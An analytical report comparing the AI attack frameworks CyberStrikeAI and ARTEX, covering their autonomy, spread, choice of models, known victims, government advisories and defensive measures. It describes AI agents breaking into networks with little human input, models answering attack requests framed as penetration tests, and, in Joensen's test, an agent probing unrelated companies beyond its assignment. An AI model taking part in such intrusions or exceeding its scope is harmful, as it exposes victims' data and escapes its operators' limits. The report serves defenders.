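The intrusions also differed in ways that count against a single campaign. ThreatRoundup reports that they began with weaknesses in several kinds of web software, and that some of the activity targeted account management systems or cloud credentials while some targeted business data, including gift card information. Gift cards suggest a thief looking for quick money, while access to a government body's accounts could interest a spy. One operator could want both, especially if agents do most of the work, but separate operators seem at least as likely.

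Microsoft therefore does not confirm that the seven cases involved CyberStrikeAI or were the work of one operator. They are evidence that attacks in this style have spread well beyond one internet provider. Counting them as more CyberStrikeAI victims would be a mistake, at least until someone finds the servers that directed the attacks.

### How much the AI decided

Zorz writes that in both Kaspersky's case and CrowdStrike's, a person picks the targets and sets the goals, and a language model decides which commands to run. Microsoft is more cautious about the attack on the internet provider, concluding that AI assisted parts of the operation but that the evidence does not establish full autonomy.

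The relay appeared within minutes of the failed connections. That timing fits either an agent solving the problem by itself or an operator who saw the failure on the console and told the agent to find another way out. Some press coverage assumed the first explanation. Decipher, for instance, writes that the operation "autonomously" set up its relay.

CrowdStrike recovered transcripts from the ARTEX campaign in which the operator stepped in at decision points with instructions in Chinese. The transcripts contain both the operator's instructions and the model's responses, so a reader can tell whether an idea came from the operator or the model. The victims' records contain only the resulting commands.

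In the attacks on the educational organisations, human involvement is clearest at the beginning. People broke in by hand and installed the implant two weeks later, and someone restarted the command and control server mostly during working hours. The two minutes of activity when the implant arrived look like an agent's work, though a prepared script could do the same routine jobs. The five hours spent mapping the domain are harder to interpret, and could reflect either an agent working steadily through a large network or a person checking in from time to time.

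The internet provider's records, by contrast, contain little about how the attack began. The hours that followed look more like continuous work by agents, with several jobs running at once and quick corrections after errors. My best guess is that a model chose most of the commands, while a person chose the victim and probably monitored the console.

Whether a person had approved each step made little practical difference to the provider's staff, since the subscriber records were exposed within minutes either way. It matters more for how many organisations one attacker can handle. Having to make a decision every few hours limits how many networks an operator can attack at once, and the long pause in the Kaspersky case may be an example of that limit. If the agents need no decisions from the operator, the main limit is the cost of running the models.

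## How CyberStrikeAI compares with ARTEX in capability and spread

The operator who attacked the internet provider later replaced CyberStrikeAI with "Hounded", a modified copy of ARTEX, on the same server. The swap was possible because the two programs do much the same job. CyberStrikeAI has more built-in features for controlling machines after a break-in. ARTEX is about eight months newer, but researchers have linked it to many more attackers and victims.

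### How much ARTEX does alone

Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) provides the closest look at attackers' use of ARTEX. Researchers at the Israeli security company saw inside operators' consoles and found that an attacker can set an objective and leave the agents to find weaknesses, exploit them and keep going, often with very little human involvement.

Some operators watch more closely. In the ARTEX transcripts that CrowdStrike recovered, the operator stepped in at decision points, and *FBI: AI Attack Kits Are Hitting Governments* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) notes that people still pick the targets and supervise the runs. But this supervision may only be occasional. ThreatRoundup also mentions an October campaign with ARTEX against more than 200 organisations. One person working eight hours a day all month would have had about an hour and a quarter for each. A group could have spent longer, but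 would still have had to leave most steps to the agents.

Kevin Joensen of Baldur Security, a Danish penetration-testing company, tried ARTEX on the company's own web domain. *ARTEX, go hack yourself* (Joensen, 2026) reports that the tool, connected to the Chinese model GLM-5.3, planned and ran the attack without human involvement. It also looked at other companies that resembled the target but weren't part of the test. By placing bait on the website, Joensen got it to start building tools to attack ARTEX itself.

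This was a single test with one model, and a stronger model might stray less. Straying mostly wastes a criminal's money, but it could lead an honest tester to break into a stranger's computers. That risk is why it matters that an operator can so easily leave ARTEX unattended.

The pace is also hard for a person to match. Huntress, which monitors its customers' computers for signs of attack, recorded more than 270 commands in an hour (*ARTEX Intrusions*), or about one every 13 seconds. A person can type that fast for a while, but not while reading each result and deciding what to do next.

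All this activity makes ARTEX noisy. The FBI says its traffic may well set off alarms, but warns that defenders have little time to respond before the agents reach their objective.

Huntress found that identifiers from the framework had leaked into the commands. Microsoft compared the attack on the internet provider with seven other intrusions whose commands also contained task labels, so labels of this kind are not unique to CyberStrikeAI. Some of those attackers could have been using ARTEX.

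### Why attackers mostly choose DeepSeek

ARTEX works with many models, but analysts who examined attackers' instances found mostly Chinese models, chiefly DeepSeek's relatively cheap Flash models. The FBI attributes this to a good balance of ability and price, and to the lack of guardrails when an operator presents the work as a penetration test.

Price matters more for an agent than for a chatbot, because after every step an agent sends the model a new request containing the goal and much of the history. Suppose each of the 270 commands in Huntress' example required a request of 20,000 tokens (the pieces of words that providers charge for). One target would then use 5.4 million tokens in an hour, and 200 targets would use more than a billion. Providers often discount repeated text, but with a model at a tenth of the price, the same budget would still cover about ten times as many targets.

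Most of the work doesn't need the best model, because much of it is reading scanner output and trying the next obvious thing. An attacker with thousands of possible victims loses little by missing a few that a better model would have broken into. A stronger model is probably worth the money against a single well-defended target.

Guardrails matter for a similar reason. A chatbot user can rephrase a refused request, but a refusal during an unattended run may leave the agents stuck until the operator comes back.

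Geography may also explain some of the preference. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their services in mainland China, and many ARTEX users seem to speak Chinese. The Hacker News, citing the security company Intezer, reports that 80% of the exposed consoles with a readable title had a Chinese interface, 19% an English one and about 1% a Korean one. These figures describe the version people installed, which may not be in their own language.

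Some attackers avoid the cost of AI models by stealing access to them. Greig describes an Amazon study of groups that used ARTEX to steal login keys for AI services, then used those keys to run the models that searched for more. An attacker with a supply of stolen keys has less reason to economise and could use the best model that doesn't refuse the task.

Nobody appears to have published a similar breakdown of the models that attackers connect to CyberStrikeAI. It accepts any service that uses OpenAI's format, so attackers could choose the same cheap models for the same reasons.

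### The two programs side by side

| | CyberStrikeAI | ARTEX |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Author | Ed1s0nZ, real name not public; ThreatBook bought the project in September 2026 | Autumn-27, named in the press as Li Puhua |
| First published | November 2025 | July 2026 |
| Programming language | Go | Go |
| Agent design | One agent, or several in three optional arrangements | A planner and workers that share a graph of findings |
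| Human approval | Optional, tool by tool | Needs little input once a task begins, though operators can step in |
| Command and control | Built in by June 2026 | Not built in; operators add other programs |
| Models | Any service that uses OpenAI's format | Many outside models; attackers mostly use DeepSeek Flash |
| First known abuse | On an attacker's server in January 2026 | Attacks since at least August 2026 |
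| Withdrawal | 26 November 2026, by ThreatBook | 8 October 2026, by its developer |

Greig, who links to a Wall Street Journal report, describes Li as a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. So both developers are probably Chinese security specialists who released their tools for authorised testing and disclaimed responsibility for other uses.

The dates of first abuse for the two tools are not quite comparable. The FBI's date for ARTEX refers to actual campaigns. CyberStrikeAI was on the FortiGate intruder's server in January, but nobody has shown that the intruder attacked anyone with it.

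Command and control is the clearest technical difference. An operator of CyberStrikeAI can direct compromised machines from the same console that ran the first scan. ARTEX has no command-and-control system of its own, but an operator can connect one through MCP, the standard CyberStrikeAI also uses to call its tools. Cisco Talos has seen ARTEX on the same servers as remote-control programs and a phishing toolkit.

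ARTEX's popularity suggests that its lack of built-in command and control hasn't put many attackers off, though a beginner might prefer to have everything in one program. Free command and control programs are easy to find, and a coding model can help install them.

The approval settings matter little for attacks, because an operator who leaves them switched off has to supervise CyberStrikeAI about as much as ARTEX.

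The FBI says ARTEX is particularly good at finding systems that get less attention than an organisation's main website, such as supplier portals, old services and the servers behind mobile apps. This strength probably comes more from AI agents in general than from ARTEX itself, since the operation at the internet provider, which involved CyberStrikeAI, also started from an obscure custom application.

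ARTEX also fails against ordinary defences. In the activity the FBI lists, agents catalogued more than 110,000 entries, such as user accounts and computers, in a Windows directory. But security software blocked agents when they tried to spread to the servers that manage a network's accounts.

### Stars and forks

GitHub stars, which work like bookmarks, and forks, which are copies of a project, are rough measures of a program's popularity. CyberStrikeAI had more than 7,400 stars and 1,300 forks, The Hacker News reports from a copy of its page archived on 10 October. The original ARTEX project collected an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars in its first ten weeks, according to the FBI.

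CyberStrikeAI had roughly four times as many stars as ARTEX, but it had been public for 11 months. Up to early October, it had gained an average of about 150 stars a week, a similar rate to ARTEX's 150 to 200.

On the day the developer removed ARTEX, someone published an English translation on GitHub. By 24 November the translation had nearly 18,500 stars and more than 6,900 forks, The Hacker News reports. That is an average of close to 2,800 stars a week, about 18 times CyberStrikeAI's.

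Much of this may have been curiosity, because the attacks in Japan and South Korea kept ARTEX in the news throughout those weeks. On 20 November, a week after the FBI's alert, people forked the translation about every two minutes. The alert was useful to defenders, but a large audience also learned from it that the program existed, worked and was still available.

Forking a project takes one click, and many people who do it never run the program. The translation had 37 forks for every 100 stars, compared with 18 for CyberStrikeAI. This is possibly because one version of ARTEX had already disappeared, and people wanted a copy of the translation in case it did too.

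### What the internet scans counted

Scans come closer to measuring use because they find running copies. Many operators leave their consoles open to the public internet. ARTEX is particularly easy to recognise because every build, including the translation and the renamed forks, shows the same icon in the browser tab.

Two companies published counts on 5 November. Censys (2026), in *ARTEX: Agentic Asbestos*, reported 1,465 machines with exposed instances. Check Point found 2,557 systems that had hosted ARTEX at some point, of which 1,608 were live and publicly accessible. The two figures for live instances are within 10% of each other, which suggests that both companies found most of what was visible. (The FBI's alert says "over 1,600". Greig credits that number to Censys, but it is closer to Check Point's.)

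Later counts were much higher. Intezer found about 4,200 ARTEX consoles online in the week up to 24 November alone. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that scans the internet for security problems, had recently begun looking for 15 AI attack frameworks every day (Shadowserver, *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild*, 2026). *Shadowserver Finds 4,000+ Exposed AI Hacking Tool Instances* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that the foundation also found about 4,200 instances. The match is a coincidence, since Intezer counted only ARTEX and Shadowserver counted AI hacking tools in general.

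For CyberStrikeAI, Team Cymru's early count was 21 addresses, and ThreatBook gave a figure of more than 2,300 networks when it announced the purchase. These are the main counts from autumn 2026:

| Who counted | What they counted | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ThreatBook | Networks running CyberStrikeAI, around the time of the purchase | More than 2,300 |
| Censys | Machines with exposed ARTEX instances, early November | 1,465 |
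| Check Point | Live ARTEX systems, early November | 1,608 |
| Check Point | Systems that had ever hosted ARTEX | 2,557 |
| JPCERT/CC | Servers suspected of AI-driven attacks since October | About 1,000 |
| Intezer | ARTEX consoles online in the week to 24 November | About 4,200 |
| Intezer | ARTEX consoles seen from 1 June to 24 November | 8,427 |
| Shadowserver | Exposed instances of AI hacking tools, late November | About 4,200 |

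### Why the counts don't line up

ThreatBook's figure of 2,300 for CyberStrikeAI and Check Point's 2,557 for ARTEX can't be compared directly to judge how common each program was. ThreatBook counted networks, and one network can contain several instances. It was also announcing a product it had just bought, so it had a reason to prefer a generous definition. Check Point counted systems about a month later and included ones that had already gone offline.

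The numbers grew so fast that counts from early and late November could differ by a factor of two even with identical methods. The length of the counting period also matters, because the median ARTEX console stayed reachable for only eight days. A total for a week therefore includes many consoles that were never online at the same time. Some of the apparent growth from about 1,600 to 4,200 may come from this.

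Intezer also counted by internet address, so a console that moved to a new server counts twice. Most consoles were short-lived, but 1,458 stayed up for 30 days or more. A short life could mean that an attacker was changing servers to avoid notice, or that someone tried the program briefly and lost interest.

Intezer acknowledges that many of these consoles belong to researchers and red teams rather than attackers. Researchers may also set up decoy consoles, which look real in a scan, to see who tries to log in.

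TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* gives one clue to the share of attackers. At least a tenth of the instances that Censys found, or roughly 150, were in use alongside other malicious tools. The true share could be well above a tenth, because an attacker can keep other tools on a separate server. It could also be lower, because red teams use many of the same programs. (The headline is misleading, since nothing had leaked. People had installed a public program and left its console open.)

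The Japanese investigation started from suspicious behaviour. The Straits Times reports that the roughly 1,000 servers it found seemed to be searching for weaknesses and trying to steal configuration files. This count is therefore a better guide to the number of attackers than a count of consoles, but it doesn't give the share of ARTEX instances that are malicious, because not all of those servers had ARTEX.

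All the scans also miss instances that their operators have hidden. The FBI expects the true number of ARTEX deployments to be significantly higher than the number of exposed consoles.

Even an exact count of instances would not measure the number of attacks, because one instance can target hundreds of organisations while others sit idle. *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns* (Poireault, 2026) reports from the Censys study that ARTEX use "could be spreading far beyond" the known campaigns, a justified caution that its headline omits.

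The fairest comparison comes from Intezer, which applied the same browser-icon method to several frameworks over the same months. The Hacker News reports that ARTEX came out far ahead of the others, even though it was the newest. Consistent with this, Cisco Talos found just over 700 reachable instances of the rival framework PentAGI in mid-November, fewer than half as many as others had found for ARTEX a week earlier.

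### Known victims and users

Investigators have named several groups that use ARTEX. None of the attacks involving CyberStrikeAI has a confirmed link to a known group.

One of the two ARTEX campaigns the FBI singles out targeted financial institutions in South Korea, where attackers stole personal information on about 67,000 people. The FBI describes these attacks as financially motivated and does not name a group.

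The second was a supply chain attack, in which the attackers went through a supplier, ConnectWise, to reach customers of its cloud backup service. Other companies use ConnectWise's software to manage their clients' computers. Greig reports that Microsoft attributed the attack to Chinese state-backed attackers.

The scale of the ConnectWise attack is uncertain. The FBI's alert of 13 November says that the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 tenants, the separate accounts of organisations further down the chain. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), a 19 November reprint of the alert, refers instead to "attempted sign-ins" to those tenants. The FBI probably corrected the text between those dates. Some attempts may have failed, so the figure is better read as the number of organisations the attackers tried to reach.

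CrowdStrike attributes the October campaign against more than 200 organisations to a group it calls Vapor Panda. It uses "Panda" for groups with ties to China. In the Amazon study, separate groups with links to China used ARTEX to steal keys for AI services. Amazon also describes a campaign against cryptocurrency exchanges, in which attackers used live deepfake video to get past identity checks.

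Researchers also found ARTEX on servers used against Japanese companies, and Microsoft lists Chinese and North Korean state groups among those that have abused it. Cisco Talos thinks most ARTEX attackers are either criminals after money or groups connected with China.

CyberStrikeAI's record of use is much shorter than ARTEX's. It is mainly the October checks on at least 19 organisations, the attacks on schools and universities in Kaspersky's study, and the attack on the internet provider. These victims are in several parts of the world and the FortiGate intruder spoke Russian, so the program has probably had more than one kind of user.

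Part of this gap could exist because ARTEX is easier for investigators to recognise. Its consoles are easy to find, and the FBI gives organisations specific signs that distinguish ARTEX attacks from other AI-driven ones. A CyberStrikeAI attack may leave nothing that identifies the program, in which case the victim can report only that AI seems to have been involved. Microsoft could identify CyberStrikeAI in just one of its eight similar cases, and only because of a console on an outside server.

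Better recognition of CyberStrikeAI might therefore add many cases to its record, but it would need hundreds more to match ARTEX. ARTEX's October campaign alone had ten times as many targets as the largest known operation using CyberStrikeAI.

### Three hours to privileged access

According to the FBI, some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access, such as control of an administrator's account, in under three hours.

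Three hours is fast, but the figure applies to "some" intrusions, probably the quickest. The alert doesn't give an average or say how many attempts failed. It cites the same source for that figure as for the ConnectWise attack, so the figure may come from a single investigation.

The closest comparable figures for CyberStrikeAI make it look either much faster or much slower than ARTEX, depending on which one is chosen. In the attack on the internet provider, the operation was querying subscriber records within about seven minutes. In Kaspersky's case, the attackers took three to four days after installing the implant to take over domain administrators' accounts.

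Neither is a like-for-like comparison. The FBI counts from when the attackers choose a target, before they have broken in. Microsoft counts from when the intruder is already inside until the operation reaches a database, which may not require an administrator's account. Kaspersky's period ends at a comparable event but includes days when little seems to have happened.

Nobody appears to have published a proper comparison of CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX. AhnLab successfully tested ARTEX on an isolated network, but the trial did not include CyberStrikeAI. A proper comparison would run both programs many times on the same practice network, with the same model and goal, and count failures as well as successes. It would then repeat the test with other models, because the choice of model could easily matter more than the choice of framework.

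### After ARTEX left GitHub

The developer removed ARTEX on 8 October, planning to continue it as a closed-source program. The number of new consoles appearing each week rose from fewer than 10 in August to between 900 and 1,300 after the removal.

ARTEX was already spreading quickly before the removal, which failed to stop it. Intezer's totals imply that 831 consoles had appeared by then, very few of them before September, so an average of nearly 150 a week must have appeared between the start of September and 8 October. The publicity about the attacks probably did more to speed up the spread than the removal did, though The Hacker News presents this as a takedown that backfired.

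The English translation must also have helped by opening the program to people who couldn't use a Chinese console. But four out of five consoles with a readable title had a Chinese interface, so most of the growth seems to have come from copies of the Chinese version.

The copies soon diverged. The security company ReversingLabs analysed 184 builds that operators had made from 11 forks. The FBI lists a commercial version among those still spreading, and Intezer lists one with nearly the same name among the forks that have been renamed. It is unclear whether the original developer is involved in the commercial version.

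This variety makes it harder for defenders to rely on lists of known addresses and files, which go out of date almost as soon as someone publishes them. The agents' behavior changes much less from one fork to the next.

At least one copy of ARTEX, which surfaced in November, contained a backdoor aimed at ARTEX's own users. It was a Docker image, a package that contains a program and everything it needs to run. Docker images are popular because they save users a tedious installation, and few people check what is inside. Someone using the backdoor to enter an attacker's ARTEX server could take the stolen passwords and the keys to the attacker's paid model account.

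It is too early to tell whether CyberStrikeAI will follow the same course. ThreatBook withdrew it only on 26 November, and it had received much less publicity than ARTEX. Its introductory file was already available in English, so a translation is unlikely to attract a new audience. CyberStrikeAI may instead slowly lose users to ARTEX, which has more people working on its forks and can run on the same servers with the same models.

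## What government agencies and threat surveys conclude

CyberStrikeAI was still the second most common AI attack framework on the internet in late November 2026, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Cyber threat actors increasingly use automated and AI-enabled tools in cyber attacks* (2026), an advisory of 21 November. ARTEX accounted for about 46% of the infrastructure the Centre had identified worldwide, CyberStrikeAI for 28% and PentAGI for 14%.

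This puts CyberStrikeAI much closer to ARTEX than Intezer's scans did. The centre doesn't give totals or explain its method, so it is hard to tell which account is more accurate. Its evidence about attacks covers only ARTEX. Servers running ARTEX have targeted Canadian organisations for several months, though the centre stresses that being targeted doesn't mean being breached.

Agencies in Switzerland, Italy and the United States issued their own warnings over the next ten days. All three name CyberStrikeAI, but only the American and Italian agencies link it to attacks.

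### CISA's "numerous incidents"

The Canadian centre contributed to CISA's alert of 30 November. CISA has observed attackers using frameworks such as ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and "Cyber Strike AI", which is almost certainly CyberStrikeAI and not the separate CyberStrike project. By November the agency had responded to "numerous incidents" involving such frameworks at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and critical infrastructure operators.

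CISA's alert draws on the agency's own cases, so it is good official evidence that attackers use CyberStrikeAI. It gives little indication of how often, because CISA doesn't match frameworks to incidents, and CyberStrikeAI could have featured in dozens of them or in one. Greig (2026) reports in *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies* that a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies had suffered such breaches.

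Cornelißen (2026) points out in *CISA warnt vor KI-Angriffsframeworks* that CISA also names no culprits and gives no technical indicators. Microsoft and Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had already reported CISA's main conclusion, that the frameworks speed up familiar methods. CISA may have reached the same view from its own incidents, but it published too little for anyone to check.

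### Four break-ins in Switzerland

In *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, published on 24 November, Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) confirmed its first cases of such attacks and reported that all of them had succeeded. Two days later its director, Florian Schütz, told the broadcaster SRF that four of five attacks had succeeded, according to Constantin (2026) in *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure*. Three of the five targeted critical infrastructure operators, and two of those succeeded. None caused a major outage.

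Four out of five is no guide to how often AI attacks work, because victims seldom notice or report the failures.

The NCSC's evidence comes from victims rather than security companies, but the agency doesn't say which frameworks the attackers used. It mentions CyberStrikeAI and ARTEX only as examples of internet-accessible AI agents, whose number it says has "almost doubled since October 2026". The Hacker News introduced the Swiss and Italian warnings in one sentence, which makes it sound as if both agencies had linked the tools to attacks.

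The doubling is hard to interpret because the NCSC doesn't give a figure, a starting date or a counting method. The NCSC probably means publicly reachable instances of frameworks, since a single instance can run dozens of agents. It is unclear whether it counted them worldwide or did the scanning itself.

The doubling also does not show that CyberStrikeAI was spreading, because growth in ARTEX alone could account for most of it. If the Canadian shares also apply to the Swiss count, 46 of every 100 instances in late November ran ARTEX, which had few instances at the start of October. If the number of instances running other frameworks had stayed the same, the total would still have nearly doubled, from a little over 54 to 100.

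### Italy and Google

The ACN, Italy's national cybersecurity agency, directly observed attacks on Italian targets. Punto Informatico's *Cyberattacchi con agenti AI* lists CyberStrikeAI among the four tools that criminals used most, along with ARTEX, PentAGI and DeepSeek Harness – Red Team. Italian coverage of the ACN's warning does not say how many attacks there were or break them down by tool, and CISA's alert has much the same gap.

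The agency's director, Andrea Quacivi, pressed chief executives about overdue updates and maintenance. Quacivi said this "technological debt" could now be fatal (quoted in Trevi, 2026, *Agenzia cyber*).

Google's November findings came from its security subsidiary Mandiant, which investigates break-ins for customers. Le Fil IA's *Artex et les autres* (2026), an AI-written summary of a French news article, mentions Mandiant's remarks on PentAGI and Cairn but not CyberStrikeAI. Mandiant considers the frameworks effective but sees attackers getting in the usual ways, through stolen login details and unpatched systems. Le Fil IA doesn't give the number of cases Mandiant based this on.

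ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes a case from an earlier Google survey in which attackers used AI agents to take over a cloud resource, then to plan, build and carry out a mass theft of login credentials, all in under six hours. The case supports what the agencies say about speed, but it is not evidence about CyberStrikeAI.

### Faster attacks or new ones?

CISA holds that the frameworks make intrusions faster and broader without changing attackers' methods. British officials agree. The UK NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* describes a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but finds none of the exploited weaknesses "new or novel", as Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*.

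CSIRT Italia, the ACN's incident response team, says that agents in the campaigns it observed combined even minor weaknesses into complex attacks, adapted as they went, and wrote malicious code in real time to get past security software. In its view, this lets attackers "with little structure" achieve results that used to require skilled people and ample resources.

Most of this is compatible with CISA's position. CISA is referring to types of action, such as exploiting a known flaw or logging in with a stolen password, and combining minor weaknesses doesn't add a new type. For example, a company's website might reveal which usernames exist, allow unlimited password guesses, and let any ordinary account open the backups. A scanner could rate each problem as minor, but together they give a stranger the company's data. Skilled attackers have always looked for such combinations, though few would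 have spent a day on a small firm. CISA expects the frameworks to increase the variety of routes attackers try.

The main disagreement is about what individual attackers can do. A framework may let a beginner do many things for the first time, even if none of them are new to attackers as a whole. If agents can write code that security software fails to recognise, defenders also lose some protection, even when the technique is old.

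The published CyberStrikeAI cases support some of CSIRT Italia's claims better than others:

- **Adapting:** The evidence is strong. At the internet provider, the operation changed its approach after failed logins and found another way out when direct connections failed.
- **Writing code during the attack:** The evidence is fairly good, since the same operation repaired and tested its own small programs. But those programs did routine jobs, and nobody has reported that they were written to get past security software.
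- **Combining minor weaknesses:** There is little evidence. None of the published cases clearly shows several minor flaws adding up to a serious one, and TrendAI described the work it saw as looking for "unlocked doors".
- **Helping weaker attackers:** The evidence is mixed. The FortiGate intruder had limited skills and got a lot of help from AI, but may not have used CyberStrikeAI for the break-ins. In Kaspersky's case, the attackers were able to break in by hand.

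The last claim also depends on what "weaker" means. Sky TG24's *Attacchi hacker in Italia, trovate tracce d'azione di agenti AI* (2026) quotes the agency's phrase "non molto strutturati", which is closer to "not very organised" than to "unskilled". Punto Informatico instead describes criminals with fewer skills. The evidence better supports the agency's wording, because the cases mostly show AI replacing staff. Similarly, an official from the DGSE, France's foreign intelligence service, said in November that one person coordinating agents can now do almost what once took a specialised team, according to Le Fil IA.

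The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security finds that people still choose the targets, set the objectives and oversee the operation in these attacks. Punto Informatico writes that the attacks need no human intervention, but the Canadian description fits the known CyberStrikeAI cases better.

CISA's conclusion may not hold for long, because operators can connect better models to the frameworks they already have. A week after its post on familiar weaknesses, the UK NCSC published a more worrying one, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, on how progress in the most advanced models changes the risk for every organisation.

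### What the agencies recommend

The dispute makes little difference to the advice. The ACN recommends measures about as conventional as CISA's: updating exposed systems or disconnecting them, protecting login details, and giving each account only the permissions it needs. An attack that combines three minor weaknesses fails if the victim has fixed any one of them.

**Patching exposed systems.** The Swiss NCSC wants organisations to install critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours of release. Attackers can study an update to find the flaw it fixes, then use AI agents to quickly find organisations that haven't installed it. A day leaves companies very little time to test an update, and a faulty one can take down a service. CISA is more flexible. It advises organisations to fix the riskiest flaws first and, if they can't update a system promptly, to take it offline or add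 other protection.

**Limiting outbound connections.** A web server mostly answers requests, so it should rarely need to contact an unfamiliar address. An implant must contact its operator's server for instructions, and stolen data has to leave the network. CISA recommends examining outgoing traffic for anything unusual. Blocking all but a few approved destinations is stronger because it doesn't depend on someone monitoring the traffic.

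CISA wants response plans to cover exposed passwords and other secrets. An intruder who controls an application can usually read whatever the application can, including its database login and any keys to other services. The logs may not show which files an agent opened, so changing all of these passwords and keys is safer than changing only those known to be stolen. Staff should cut off the intruder first, or the new ones may be stolen too.

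**Alerting on bursts of activity.** Agents work fast and fail often, which leaves many traces. CISA advises watching for sudden high volumes of activity and for disabled security tools. Mandiant also found the frameworks noisy, with some agents interfering with each other, although it expects them to become stealthier. Backups and authorised penetration tests also cause bursts, so whoever receives the alerts needs to know when they are scheduled.

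Investigators sometimes leave an intruder alone for a while to learn how far the intrusion has spread. That delay can be too long when the attacker uses AI agents, so containment may have to come first. CISA advises organisations to decide in advance who may take which containment steps, and to test those steps. Night staff can then disconnect a server without waiting for a manager's approval. Disconnecting a server is usually better than switching it off, which erases its memory and any evidence in it.

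### Which measures would have worked

The two intrusions with the best forensic records, Kaspersky's and Microsoft's, give quite different answers:

| Measure | Schools and universities | Internet provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patching exposed systems | Depends on how the attackers got into the database server | Perhaps not, because a custom application gets no updates from an outside supplier |
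| Limiting outbound connections | Probably, by cutting the implant off from its server | Only with limits on every server, since the intruder relayed traffic through a neighbour |
| Changing exposed passwords | Could have slowed the spread, if staff had noticed the break-in | Too late for the first database queries, but could have stopped later ones |
| Alerting on bursts | Yes, with days to spare before the data theft | Too late for the first queries |
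| Containing before investigating | Yes, at any point in the first two weeks if staff had noticed the break-in | Could have prevented the spread to other servers, if staff had acted within minutes |

The schools and universities would probably have needed only an alert on the burst of activity when the implant arrived, followed by immediate containment.

The first queries at the internet provider came within about seven minutes, so the protection had to be in place beforehand. The Swiss NCSC recommends regular penetration tests, which are particularly useful for custom software because nobody else is looking for its flaws. A tester might have found the weakness before the attackers did, perhaps using a framework similar to CyberStrikeAI.

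The ACN also recommends limits on how often an application can make requests and how much data it can export at once. These limits could have prevented the theft of the whole subscriber database. However, the intruder began by counting and sampling records, and a few small queries would probably have stayed below the limits.
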